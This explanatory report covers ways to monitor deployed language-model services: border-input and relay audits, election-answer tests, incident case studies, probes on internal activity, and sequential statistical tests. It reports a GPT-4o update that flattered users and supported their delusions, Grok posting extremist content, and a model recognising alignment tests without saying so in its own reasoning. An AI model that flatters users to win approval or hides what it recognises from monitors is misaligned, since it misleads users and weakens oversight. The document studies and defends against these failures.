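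The method uses border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are practically tied as the most likely next token. Rounding errors and server conditions determine which token comes out, so the reply varies even at temperature zero. A slight change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then consistently returns one token. In the researchers' mathematical analysis, as the temperature approaches zero, the test's signal-to-noise ratio falls to zero for an ordinary prompt and grows without limit for a tied one.

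Testers can find border inputs by sending many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping the ones that get different replies. They then record 50 replies to each of five border inputs as a reference, and send each of those five prompts three times at every later check. If two tokens are equally likely, a prompt will get three identical replies a quarter of the time by chance (2 × 0.5^3 = 0.25). All five prompts will do so in only about one in 1,000 checks (0.25^5).

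On altered copies of nine models, the method reached an accuracy of 0.90 for $2.20 a year, with a complete test every hour. The next-best text-only method, a version of model equality testing, reached 0.61 at that cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88.

The team found border inputs at 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. They excluded endpoints that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, so the results don't cover the more expensive models that a hospital might prefer. The method also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because this hid the first token too.

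In a separate trial, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. The hosting company Together AI's public changelog explains one of them. On January 29, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Customers who had written the old name into their software got the new model unless they read the changelog and acted on it.

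### Resellers

A hospital that buys access through a reseller also risks getting a different model from the one it pays for. The reseller passes requests on to other companies' models and can save money by substituting a cheaper one.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, test for this by asking a model to choose at random from a short list of options, such as numbers, letters or colours. Models tend to pick some options more often than others, and which ones they pick most differs between models. The tester sends each of five such prompts to the reseller 50 times and compares the choices with 1,000 stored replies per prompt from a trusted source, usually the developer's own API.

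A chi-squared test gives a p-value for each prompt. The method then averages tan(π(0.5 − p)) over the five prompts and converts the result back into a single p-value. This lets one revealing prompt outweigh several uninformative ones. If one prompt has a p-value of 0.0001 and the other four have 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.0005.

The researchers tried all 240 ways of passing off one of 16 models as another and ran 1,000 audits for each. For the four models they studied most closely, more than 99.5% of audits gave the right verdict, and each audit cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents. These were controlled trials, so they don't show how many resellers cheat. A dishonest reseller could also learn to recognise the five prompts and send only those to the real model.

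A failed audit doesn't prove fraud either. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same and changed only its settings or instructions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of audits after each minor change, such as a neutral system prompt. DeepSeek's Flash model passed at most 1% after moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer in lowercase. A reseller that adds its own instruction could therefore fail the audit while serving the model it advertises, although a customer might want to know about the added instruction too.

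### Repeating questions with known answers

A model's answers can go out of date even if the model stays the same, so testers have to ask it real questions and check the replies. McQue (2026) reported on one such test for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Ahead of the US midterm elections in November 2026, the Dewey Square Group is putting voters' questions to seven chatbots in an ongoing study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good.

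Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story, reports that in October 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

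Anthropic objected that the testers had done part of the work through the developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had found Claude's answers there comparable to those on the website, but it made that comparison internally, so outsiders can't easily judge it. In a 2024 article in the Las Vegas Sun, researchers who had tested five models on election questions through developer interfaces had already warned that the public chatbots don't always give the same answers.

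Claude's public version was also changing around the same time. Anthropic told NPR that it had recently updated the website's default instructions to improve responses to requests for voting advice. In mid-October, Anthropic announced that it would add official voting data from the nonprofit Democracy Works, according to The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026). A comparison between the website and the interface that was accurate at the beginning of the month might have been out of date by the end.

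Error rates from different tests are hard to compare. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), reports that 29% of answers to its general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, about twice the 13.9% in the NPR story. But more than half of those faulty answers were only incomplete or unclear. Inaccurate and outdated answers made up 12% of the total, which is close to the NPR figure. To tell whether a chatbot has changed, testers need to repeat the same questions, mark the answers by the same rules, and test the version the public uses.

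Outside testers can't tell how many people a model's errors reach, because only the provider can see what users ask. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), for example, reports that about 0.51% of conversations in a one-week sample were about elections or voting.

### What to do after an alarm

Log-probability tracking and border inputs can show that a model service has changed, but not whether it has become less safe. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 directly answered 21% of 100 sensitive questions in March 2023 and 5% in June. When they added a well-known jailbreak (wording designed to get around refusals), the share fell from 78% in March to 31% in June. The June version, which broke customers' code, was therefore safer on both measures. A tracker comparing the two versions would have raised the same alarm if both shares had risen.

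The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that a service is unchanged. If a provider loosened a separate classifier that screens only requests about biology, the model's reply to "x" would stay the same and the tracker would not detect the change. A fault can also affect only some requests. Infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 went undetected for weeks and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

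A tracker would at least have given the hospital the date of a change, which was missing from its records in September. The hospital could then have rerun the 60 planted emergencies and had clinicians grade a new set of drafts, and the results would have helped it decide whether the approval should stand. It would still have had to ask the provider what had changed. The most useful answer would have been a signed record of the model and software the provider was running.

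## What monitoring of live use shows and misses

Unlike outside testers, the company that runs a service can look at what real users ask and what they get back. But it has to decide which conversations to examine, and it often doesn't know what the right answer would have been.

### Ways to watch a running service

The most direct method is to read a sample of conversations. A reviewer can notice a problem that nobody thought to test for, if the sample contains it. One of Anthropic's faults in August 2025 initially affected 0.8% of requests to a model. A random sample of 100 requests to that model would have a 55% chance of including at least one affected request (1 − 0.992^100). The reviewer would then have to recognise one poor answer as a sign of a fault rather than an ordinary mistake. With weekly reviews, the problem may also be a week old by then.

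Companies with millions of users can read only a tiny fraction of their conversations, and many users would object to anyone reading them. Some companies therefore use a model to read them instead. Anthropic's tool Clio summarises conversations, groups similar ones and shows staff a description of each group. This can reveal a use that nobody planned, such as patients asking an appointment assistant about drug doses, once enough people have adopted it. Clio is bad at revealing rare events, because a description of a very small group could identify someone. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), also quotes Clio's developers as saying that the tool can't establish what a user intended and that patterns in one company's traffic may not hold for another's.

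Automated classifiers can check every message and block one within seconds, but they detect only the kinds of problem their developers built them for. They also produce many false alarms when the problem is rare. Suppose a service handles a million messages a day, 100 of which ask for help with a crime. A classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 90 real cases and about 10,000 innocent messages. Fewer than one flag in 100 will be correct, and someone will have to review the flags to find the real cases.

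User complaints can reveal problems that nobody predicted. They are slow to reveal subtle faults, since one person can't easily tell a worse model from an unlucky answer. They also come from an unrepresentative group of users. Someone who likes a wrong answer has no reason to complain about it, and a participant in one of NIST's workshops pointed out that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

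A company can also run an A/B test, releasing a change to a few users first and comparing them with everyone else. The other users serve as a control group, so the company can attribute a difference to the change. The test works for effects that appear while it is running and that the company has chosen to measure. The hospital could try its shorter, warmer replies in one clinic for two weeks and compare how heavily the nurses edit the drafts. It would learn little about emergencies, because one clinic might see only a handful in that time.

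Incident reports come last, after someone has noticed harm. Public databases collect them, but each database has its own criteria, and a workshop participant complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Reports work worst when harm is spread over thousands of people, because each person has little to report. Legal duties to report can fill some gaps, but only for incidents that someone has recognised.

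### GPT-4o in April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them to act impulsively. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that it had supported users' delusions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's account of how this happened. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal in training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) in check.

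The automated evaluations and a small A/B test with users generally looked good. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

OpenAI also uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, in its A/B tests. The company had trained the model partly to win users' approval and then treated that approval as evidence that the model was ready, a test that a flattering model is likely to pass. The expert testers were judging something other than user approval, so their doubts deserved more weight than their small number suggested. OpenAI has since said that it will block releases over concerns of this kind, even when the metrics look good.

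OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it saw that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It edited the system prompt that night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It didn't say what share of users were affected. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions 500 million active users, but many of them may not have used the new version in those few days, or may not have asked it anything that invited flattery.

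### Claude in August and September 2025

Anthropic's faults that summer were in the software that serves its models, and the models had not changed. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes three overlapping bugs. From August 5, Anthropic's system sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change to how the system distributed traffic increased that share, which reached 16% two days later. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was in a compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, and sometimes caused the system to discard the most likely next token.

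Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users noticed, but their early reports looked like normal variation in feedback. The bugs also caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed contradictory. When complaints jumped on August 29, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's change. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the company identified the faults only after numerous user reports.

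About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. This is far above the 0.8% rate for individual requests because each person sends many requests. Even at a steady 0.8%, someone who sent 45 requests would have a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted. In practice the errors were less evenly spread, since follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server and some users had many more misrouted messages that month than others.

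The effect also depended on where a customer bought access. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. A hospital using Vertex AI would have had almost no reason to withdraw its approval, while one that bought the same model directly from Anthropic would have had good reason to do so.

### Grok in May and July 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone edited the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X. Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about a baseball player's salary or business software. In a statement reprinted by VentureBeat, xAI said that the edit was unauthorised and had circumvented its review process for prompts. Any tests in that process therefore could not have caught the edit.

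The replies were public, so users and journalists saw them at once. Grok stopped within a few hours, but xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reports that an xAI co-founder had already blamed an employee for an unapproved edit in February. This time xAI promised to publish its prompts, tighten its review and set up a round-the-clock team to handle incidents that automated systems missed.

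Less than two months later, late on July 7, xAI updated code that supplied instructions to the same chatbot, Grok. Grok then praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks about people's surnames, and the faulty update stayed live for 16 hours. xAI said it evaluates each new model before connecting it to the account, but this fault was in the code around the model. The company says it noticed the posts on the morning of July 8. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) quotes a post from Grok's account that also credits X's users.

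xAI then tested the instructions piece by piece to find the ones responsible. Willison (2025) reproduces the list, which includes a line telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and another telling it to match the tone of the post it was answering. The second could pass a test on ordinary posts and still do great harm in reply to an extremist one.

### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

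Users complained for about six weeks in March and April 2026 that Claude Code had become worse, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three product changes.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. Its tests had correctly shown a slight loss of quality and a large gain in speed. It announced the change, and users could switch back, although most didn't. Anthropic reversed the decision in April after enough users objected. It had misjudged which side of the trade-off they would prefer, even though no monitor had failed.

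On March 26, Anthropic introduced a change that was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after an hour's break. Because of a bug, the program cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The change passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company, and finding the cause took more than a week.

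On April 16, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of Claude's messages. Several weeks of testing had found no regression. After complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop.

The model's weights and the API did not change during any of this. A tracker that sent "x" to the API every hour would have found nothing. After the faults of 2025, Anthropic had promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing of its production systems. Those measures fit the 2025 faults well because they were in how the model was served, but the 2026 faults were in the product built on top of it.

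### How long the faults lasted

| Change | Time live | Published share of users affected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | About 4 days | None |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 30 days until the main fix, 44 until the last platform had it | About 30% of Claude Code users |
| Stray characters in Claude's answers | 8 days for Sonnet 4 | None |
| Grok prompt edit, May | A few hours | None found; the replies were public |
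| Grok code update, July | 16 hours | None found; the replies were public |
| Claude Code, lower default effort | 34 days | None |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning | 15 days | None |
| Claude Code, length limits | 4 days | None |

The most obvious faults ended soonest. A single screenshot showed that something was wrong with Grok, but a programmer with a forgetful assistant had nothing to compare it with. A draft reply that is slightly worse than last month's but still plausible would be much closer to the programmer's case. The table also includes only faults that someone eventually found, so it can't show how long undetected faults last.

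Several of the faults arose because changes interacted. The parts of the GPT-4o update had looked fine separately. Anthropic's traffic change of August 29 did harm only by multiplying the effect of a bug from August 5, and the length limits caused damage in combination with other edits to the prompt. Srivastava's scheme for deciding which evidence to retest treats each recorded change separately, so all of these changes could have passed.

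### Monitors that read internal activity

All of these methods rely on what people write and what the system does in response. A provider can also monitor the model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers it computes to produce each token.

The simplest monitor of this kind is a probe. Developers run the model on examples they have labelled, such as honest and deceptive answers, and record the internal activity for each one as a list of numbers, h. They then choose a list of weights, w, and a constant, b, so that the score w·h + b tends to be high for deceptive answers and low for honest ones. In live use, they calculate the score for each reply and flag any reply that scores above a threshold. This takes little extra computation because the model computes h anyway.

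Other tools translate a model's internal activity into text that a person can read. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that this was proving feasible, although fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Such tools are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

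Better monitors of a model's internal activity would help with problems that its text doesn't reveal. In UK AISI's security exercises, Mythos 5 mentioned alignment testing far more often when researchers asked afterwards than in its own reasoning. A reliable reading of its internal activity could show how often it had recognised the test. But to check that such a reading is reliable, researchers need cases where they already know the answer, and these are hard to find outside artificial experiments.

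A model's written reasoning is easier to monitor, but developers might have to accept a slightly weaker model or higher running costs to keep it informative. Rao and colleagues quote researchers who expect this "monitorability tax".

A provider that updates a model must also recheck any monitor of its internal activity before relying on it. A probe's weights fit one version of the model, and the same score may mean something different after an update. The hospital can't do this check because the API doesn't give it the internal activity. It could reasonably ask the provider to report alarms, but the absence of alarms would add little to its case for keeping the assistant.

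### What practitioners told NIST

Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025, with more than 200 participants from government, companies and universities, and reviewed 87 papers. They sorted their findings into six categories of monitoring. The examples in the last column apply these categories to the hospital.

| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Are the drafts as accurate as in January? |
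| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Do some requests go to the wrong server? |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and is the quality high? | Do nurses still read each draft carefully? |
| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | Can a message trick the search tool? |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and policies? | Do patient records stay where the law allows? |
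| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Do reassuring replies lead patients to delay care? |

Both the workshops and the papers covered operational and compliance monitoring less than the other categories. Anthropic's 2025 faults were operational, so this may be an oversight. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues interpret as a possible sign that researchers have neglected them.

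Participants said that they lacked trusted standards for monitoring and often didn't know what to measure. They wanted baselines and agreed thresholds for how much deterioration should trigger a review. Logs are often scattered across systems, and companies share little information about incidents. One participant said the plan for what to do after detecting an anomaly was unclear. This is a serious gap for an approval, because detecting a problem protects people only if a named person can restrict or stop the system.

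The report collects expert opinion. It doesn't measure how often monitoring catches a fault or how much delay it prevents, and a problem many people raised isn't necessarily the most important one. The literature search also ended in June 2025, before most of the cases described above.

### When nobody knows the right answer

To calculate an error rate, a monitor needs ground truth, a reliable record of what the correct output would have been. Researchers quoted by Rao and colleagues say such a record is often late, expensive or unavailable in live use. If the hospital's assistant fails to flag a heart attack, the hospital may find out only when the patient arrives by ambulance, and it may never find out if the ambulance goes elsewhere.

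The hospital could use the nurses' edits as a substitute. A rise in heavy edits would be a useful warning. A fall could mean that the drafts had improved, or that the nurses had begun to approve them without reading closely. To tell the two apart, the hospital would need to repeat its January test with faulty drafts.

Even complete records don't always settle whether a model is fair. Vadlamani and colleagues discuss COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that it was biased because it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Using the same data, the developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates across racial groups. An approval therefore has to state in advance which measure counts, or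 a company can choose the favourable one after seeing the results.

### Privacy

Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. In 2025 these limits prevented them from examining many of the exchanges they needed to reproduce the bugs. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company acknowledging that its privacy practices had made the investigation harder.

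This conflict is harder to resolve for the hospital, which can read the faulty drafts but can't inspect the provider's servers, while the provider may have no right to read the patients' messages. Removing names isn't always enough, because times and details of activity can still identify someone. As a practical compromise, the hospital could keep a set of invented messages that reproduce common faults and send those to the provider without exposing a patient.

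Both miss some use. Workshop participants mentioned employees who use AI services on their personal accounts. If nurses paste messages into a public chatbot, the hospital's logs contain no record of it and may show an unexplained drop in use of the approved assistant.

### Companies reporting on themselves

Most of what outsiders know about these cases comes from the companies responsible. Their accounts are unusually detailed, but even a candid one can be incomplete at first. On September 9, 2025, Anthropic's public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two bugs as resolved. Three days later Anthropic added that one of them had also affected Claude Opus 3, and its September 17 postmortem described three bugs. A hospital that had closed its own review on September 9 would have had to reopen it.

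There are conflicting explanations for Grok's behaviour in July. xAI blamed outdated code and said the fault was independent of the underlying model. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) points to a change to Grok's published instructions over the July 4 weekend that told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, complained that he had spent hours on the system prompt but that too much "garbage" was coming in at the level of the underlying model, according to Maginative (2025). All three may have contributed. If Musk was right, though, removing the code would have left part of the problem in place, and outsiders had no way to check.

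Companies also choose what to disclose. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed the alarming details in Anthropic's August 2026 report, but his favourable view depended on the company "not silently omitting the worst of it". Participants in NIST's workshops said companies had little incentive to report incidents. A customer can partly protect itself by keeping its own dated record of drafts, edits and complaints and comparing it with what the provider says.

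### Copies that no developer can observe

If the hospital downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on its own computers, it would hold the exact weights and control the serving software. A change like September's could then happen only if someone at the hospital made it. Patients' messages would also stay in the building.

The developer, however, couldn't count how many people used the model, notice that they were using it for something new or detect that someone had fine-tuned it to remove its safeguards. Workshop participants raised this kind of fine-tuning in connection with child sexual abuse material and said many organisations weren't monitoring for it. Companies that host open-weight models can monitor their own traffic, but nobody can monitor all the private copies.

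Complaints would be scattered too. Anthropic found its bugs because thousands of people used the same service and complained to the same company. If a hundred hospitals each ran a private copy, each might see one strange draft and dismiss it.

Repair is also harder with open-weight models. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o for everyone in about a day. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version and a warning, but it can't withdraw copies already in use. One participant called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". The hospital would have to watch for the warning, install the new version and decide which of its January tests to run again.

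## The statistics of repeated approval

After each change, the hospital reruns some of its January tests and decides whether the new results justify keeping the approval. Even if the chance of a wrong decision is small each time, the chance of making at least one wrong decision grows with each change. Most standard formulas for judging test results don't account for this because they assume that the test happens only once.

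### What a test without failures can rule out

As in the hospital's emergency test, a system that fails in a fraction p of cases has a (1 − p)^n chance of passing n independent trials without a failure. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the p for which that chance is 5%. Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, the bound is roughly 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) credited this rule to the statistician Hanley and recommended it to surgeons reporting keyhole operations with no deaths.

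For the hospital's 60 planted emergencies, the rule gives an upper bound of 5%, and the exact one-sided bound is 4.9%. The two-sided interval quoted earlier gave 6.0% because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error at its upper end. Sixty clean results therefore exclude an assistant that misses one emergency in twenty if the hospital uses the exact one-sided bound, but not if it uses the two-sided interval. The hospital should choose between them before it sees the results.

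Excluding a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 47,000. A hospital that sees 20 real emergencies a month would need 125 years to collect 30,000 trials. A provider with a million conversations a day could collect them in an hour, but someone would have to check each one. At that scale, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would still mean 100 failures a day.

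The trials also have to resemble real use. If the hospital took 300 emergencies and had a model reword each one 100 times, it would have 30,000 messages. But an assistant that missed one wording would probably miss many other wordings of the same emergency. In the worst case, the test would count as only 300 trials, and the bound would be 1%. A material change restarts the count, because the old trials were of a different system. No finite test can bound the failure rate of a system that behaves differently after testing ends.

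The 3/n rule gives an upper limit, not a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits out of caution can lead to worse decisions later. Suppose nurses working alone miss 3% of emergencies. If the hospital assumes that the assistant misses 5%, the upper limit after 60 clean trials, it may reject an assistant that is much better than the nurses. The article recommends combining the data with existing knowledge, expressed as a Bayesian prior, which states how likely each failure rate seemed before the test. The assistant's record at other hospitals could supply one, if those hospitals use a similar system. A hospital that wants a neutral prior still has to choose one, and the choice affects the result. After 60 clean trials, two common ones give average failure rates of 1.6% and 0.8%.

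### Why ordinary tests fail when repeated

An ordinary test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. If the hospital runs one every week on new drafts, and the tests are independent, its chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or about 93%.

Testing all the data collected so far each week, instead of only the latest week's, lowers the chance of a false alarm over 52 looks, but only to around 30%. The chance falls because the weekly tests share data, so their errors tend to occur together. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, note that statisticians have criticised this kind of repeated testing since at least the 1940s. They cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results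 were significant.

Monitoring software makes it easy to check the results after every new case. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) applied a standard test this way to the scores of an AI grader that had not changed. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another. It also appeared to detect real changes quickly, but some of those alarms came before the change had happened.

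The simplest correction divides the 5% among the 52 tests, which leaves about 0.1% for each. This controls false alarms but makes the tests much less sensitive. Suppose clinicians check 100 drafts a week and the normal error rate is 1%. An uncorrected test would raise an alarm at four errors and a corrected one at six. If the error rate doubled, the chance of an alarm in any given week would be 14% with the uncorrected test and less than 2% with the corrected one.

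A monitor with no end date can't divide its error allowance equally, because the number of tests is infinite. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, consider a schedule that gives test number i a level of 6δ/(π²i²), so that the levels of all the tests add up to the total allowance, δ. With δ at 5%, the first weekly test gets 3% and the fifty-second gets about 0.001%. If monitoring starts in January, a fault that begins in December would have to be far more obvious to be detected than one that begins in the first week.

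### A test that can run continuously

A sequential test stays valid however often someone checks the results. The simplest kind keeps a running score. Suppose the hospital approved an error rate of 1% and wants to know whether it has risen to 2%. The hospital needs labelled cases, meaning drafts that someone has confirmed are right or wrong.

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. After each labelled case, work out how probable the result would be at an error rate of 2%, and divide by how probable it would be at 1%. This number is the likelihood ratio. It is 0.02/0.01 = 2 for an error and 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99, for a correct draft.
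3. Multiply the score by the likelihood ratio.
4. Raise an alarm if the score reaches 20.

Five errors in the first 100 drafts would leave the score at about 12, while six would take it to about 25 and trigger the alarm.

A threshold of 20 keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 5%. If the error rate is still 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 0.02 + 0.98 = 1, so the average score stays at 1 however long the test runs. If the hospital stops as soon as the score reaches 20, and this happens with probability q, those runs contribute at least 20q to the average. The score can't be negative, so no other runs can offset them, and 20q can't be more than 1. The chance of ever raising a false alarm, q, is therefore at most 1/20. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) gives the general result, Ville's inequality, which states that the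 chance of such a score ever reaching 1/α is at most α.

Ramdas and colleagues compare the score to the money held by a gambler who starts with one unit and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, no strategy can reliably make money, so a gambler who turns one unit into 20 has good evidence against the claim. The gambler may stop at any time but has to place each bet before seeing the result. Likewise, the hospital has to fix its multipliers before it knows whether a draft was right.

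If the error rate has doubled, the logarithm of the score grows by an average of 0.02 × ln 2 + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.99) = 0.003914 per case. It has to reach ln 20 = 2.996, which takes roughly 2.996/0.003914 = 765 labelled cases. The true average is somewhat higher, because the last error usually carries the score past 20. At 50 labelled drafts a week, the hospital would need about 15 weeks. An assistant that writes 1,000 drafts a week would have produced about 300 wrong ones by then, compared with 150 at the old rate.

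The same calculation gives very different answers for other changes.

| Old error rate | New error rate | Labelled cases needed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | About 7,700 |
| 1% | 2% | About 765 |
| 1% | 5% | About 73 |
| 5% | 10% | About 145 |

A small hospital can therefore detect a serious decline within weeks but may never have enough cases to detect a doubling of a very rare error. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) likewise finds, in theory, that the expected detection delay shrinks as the added harm grows.

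A test designed for a rise to 2% can also miss a smaller rise. If the true rate is 1.5%, the score grows slowly and takes about 7,500 cases to reach 20. Below about 1.44%, the score tends to shrink, and the alarm may never come. One remedy is to divide the starting score among several tests, each designed for a different rise, and add up their scores. The 5% limit still holds, but each test starts with a lower score and takes longer to reach the alarm.

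A long period of good service also makes the test slower to detect a later rise in errors. After 1,000 drafts at the approved rate of 1%, the score will typically have fallen to about 0.04. If the error rate then doubles, the test needs about 1,560 further cases to detect it, twice as many as at the start. A method called CUSUM fixes this by resetting the score to 1 before the next multiplication whenever it has dropped below 1. On average, it would detect a doubling of the hospital's error rate about 600 cases after the change, whenever the change happened.

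A monitor that keeps restarting, however, will eventually raise a false alarm. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, therefore control the average run length, the average number of cases before a false alarm. For the hospital, this would be roughly 7,000 cases, or one false alarm every two to three years at 50 cases a week. This seems a better choice for a service that may run for years, provided a false alarm leads to a review rather than an automatic shutdown.

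These examples assume the hospital knows both error rates exactly. With language models, testers often have to estimate the likelihood ratio. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes E-valuator, a method that runs a sequential test while a model is still working on an answer. A separate program scores the work after each step, and E-valuator compares how probable those scores would be for a wrong answer and for a right one. It learns these probabilities from past answers, so the limit on false alarms holds only with high probability.

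### Tracking the error rate of a deployed model

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a monitor that can be used without knowing the error rates in advance. It uses the original test results to calculate an upper bound, U, on the error rate before release. As labels arrive from live use, it calculates a lower bound, L, on the average error rate since release, using a formula that stays valid even when the results are checked constantly. It raises an alarm when L is greater than U plus a tolerance the user has chosen. The method works for any score with a fixed minimum and maximum, and it requires no assumption about how patients or their messages will change.

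The tolerance matters because many changes do no harm. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small model to read handwritten digits and then distorted the images in several ways. Only moving the digits within the image, which looks harmless to a person, consistently made the model much worse. A monitor that checked only for unusual images might have raised an alarm for every distortion.

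The monitor is conservative, though. In a simulation with 1,000 pre-release test cases and a tolerance of five percentage points, uncertainty in the original error rate added about 2.5 points, so the live error rate had to be at least 7.5 points above the original estimate before the monitor could raise an alarm. To detect a smaller decline, a hospital would have to grade more drafts both before and after launch.

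Averaging over the whole period since release also delays the alarm. Suppose the assistant makes errors in 5% of its first 1,000 drafts and then in 20%. The average doesn't pass 10% until 500 more drafts have gone by, even if the hospital labels every one.

An alarm from any of these methods also fails to identify the cause, since drift can begin with the users or in any part of the system, as *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

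### Late and missing labels

A monitor can't react to an error before someone has labelled it. If the hospital labels 25 drafts a day but learns the true answer only after 30 days, detecting a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2% takes about 61 days instead of 31. In some fields, the delay is much longer. Feng, Emerson and Simon's study of updates to medical software discusses a cancer blood test whose result is judged by whether a doctor diagnoses cancer within 30 months. The developer could release several versions before learning how good the first one was. Log-probability tracking needs no labels, but it can show only that the model has changed.

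When there are only a few human labels, another model can label many more cases, and the human labels can then be used to correct for that model's mistakes. Suppose an AI grader finds errors in 4% of 1,500 drafts. Clinicians then grade a separate random sample of 100 drafts and find errors in seven, while the AI grader finds errors in five of the same 100. The corrected estimate is 4% + (7% − 5%) = 6%. The correction works even if the grader is poor, although the estimate is then less precise.

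Zhang, Cai and colleagues built a sequential monitor on this idea in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026). They tested it on a small language model that answered questions, with one true label and 15 machine labels at each step. From step 200, they introduced questions that the model tended to get wrong. The average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and a monitor that used only the true labels raised one at about step 530.

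The machine labels therefore reduced the delay from about 250 steps to 220, a useful but modest gain. Better graders helped more, and with GPT-4.1 the alarm came at about step 450. The researchers allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm in most of their experiments, so a hospital that wanted 5% would have to wait longer for an alarm.

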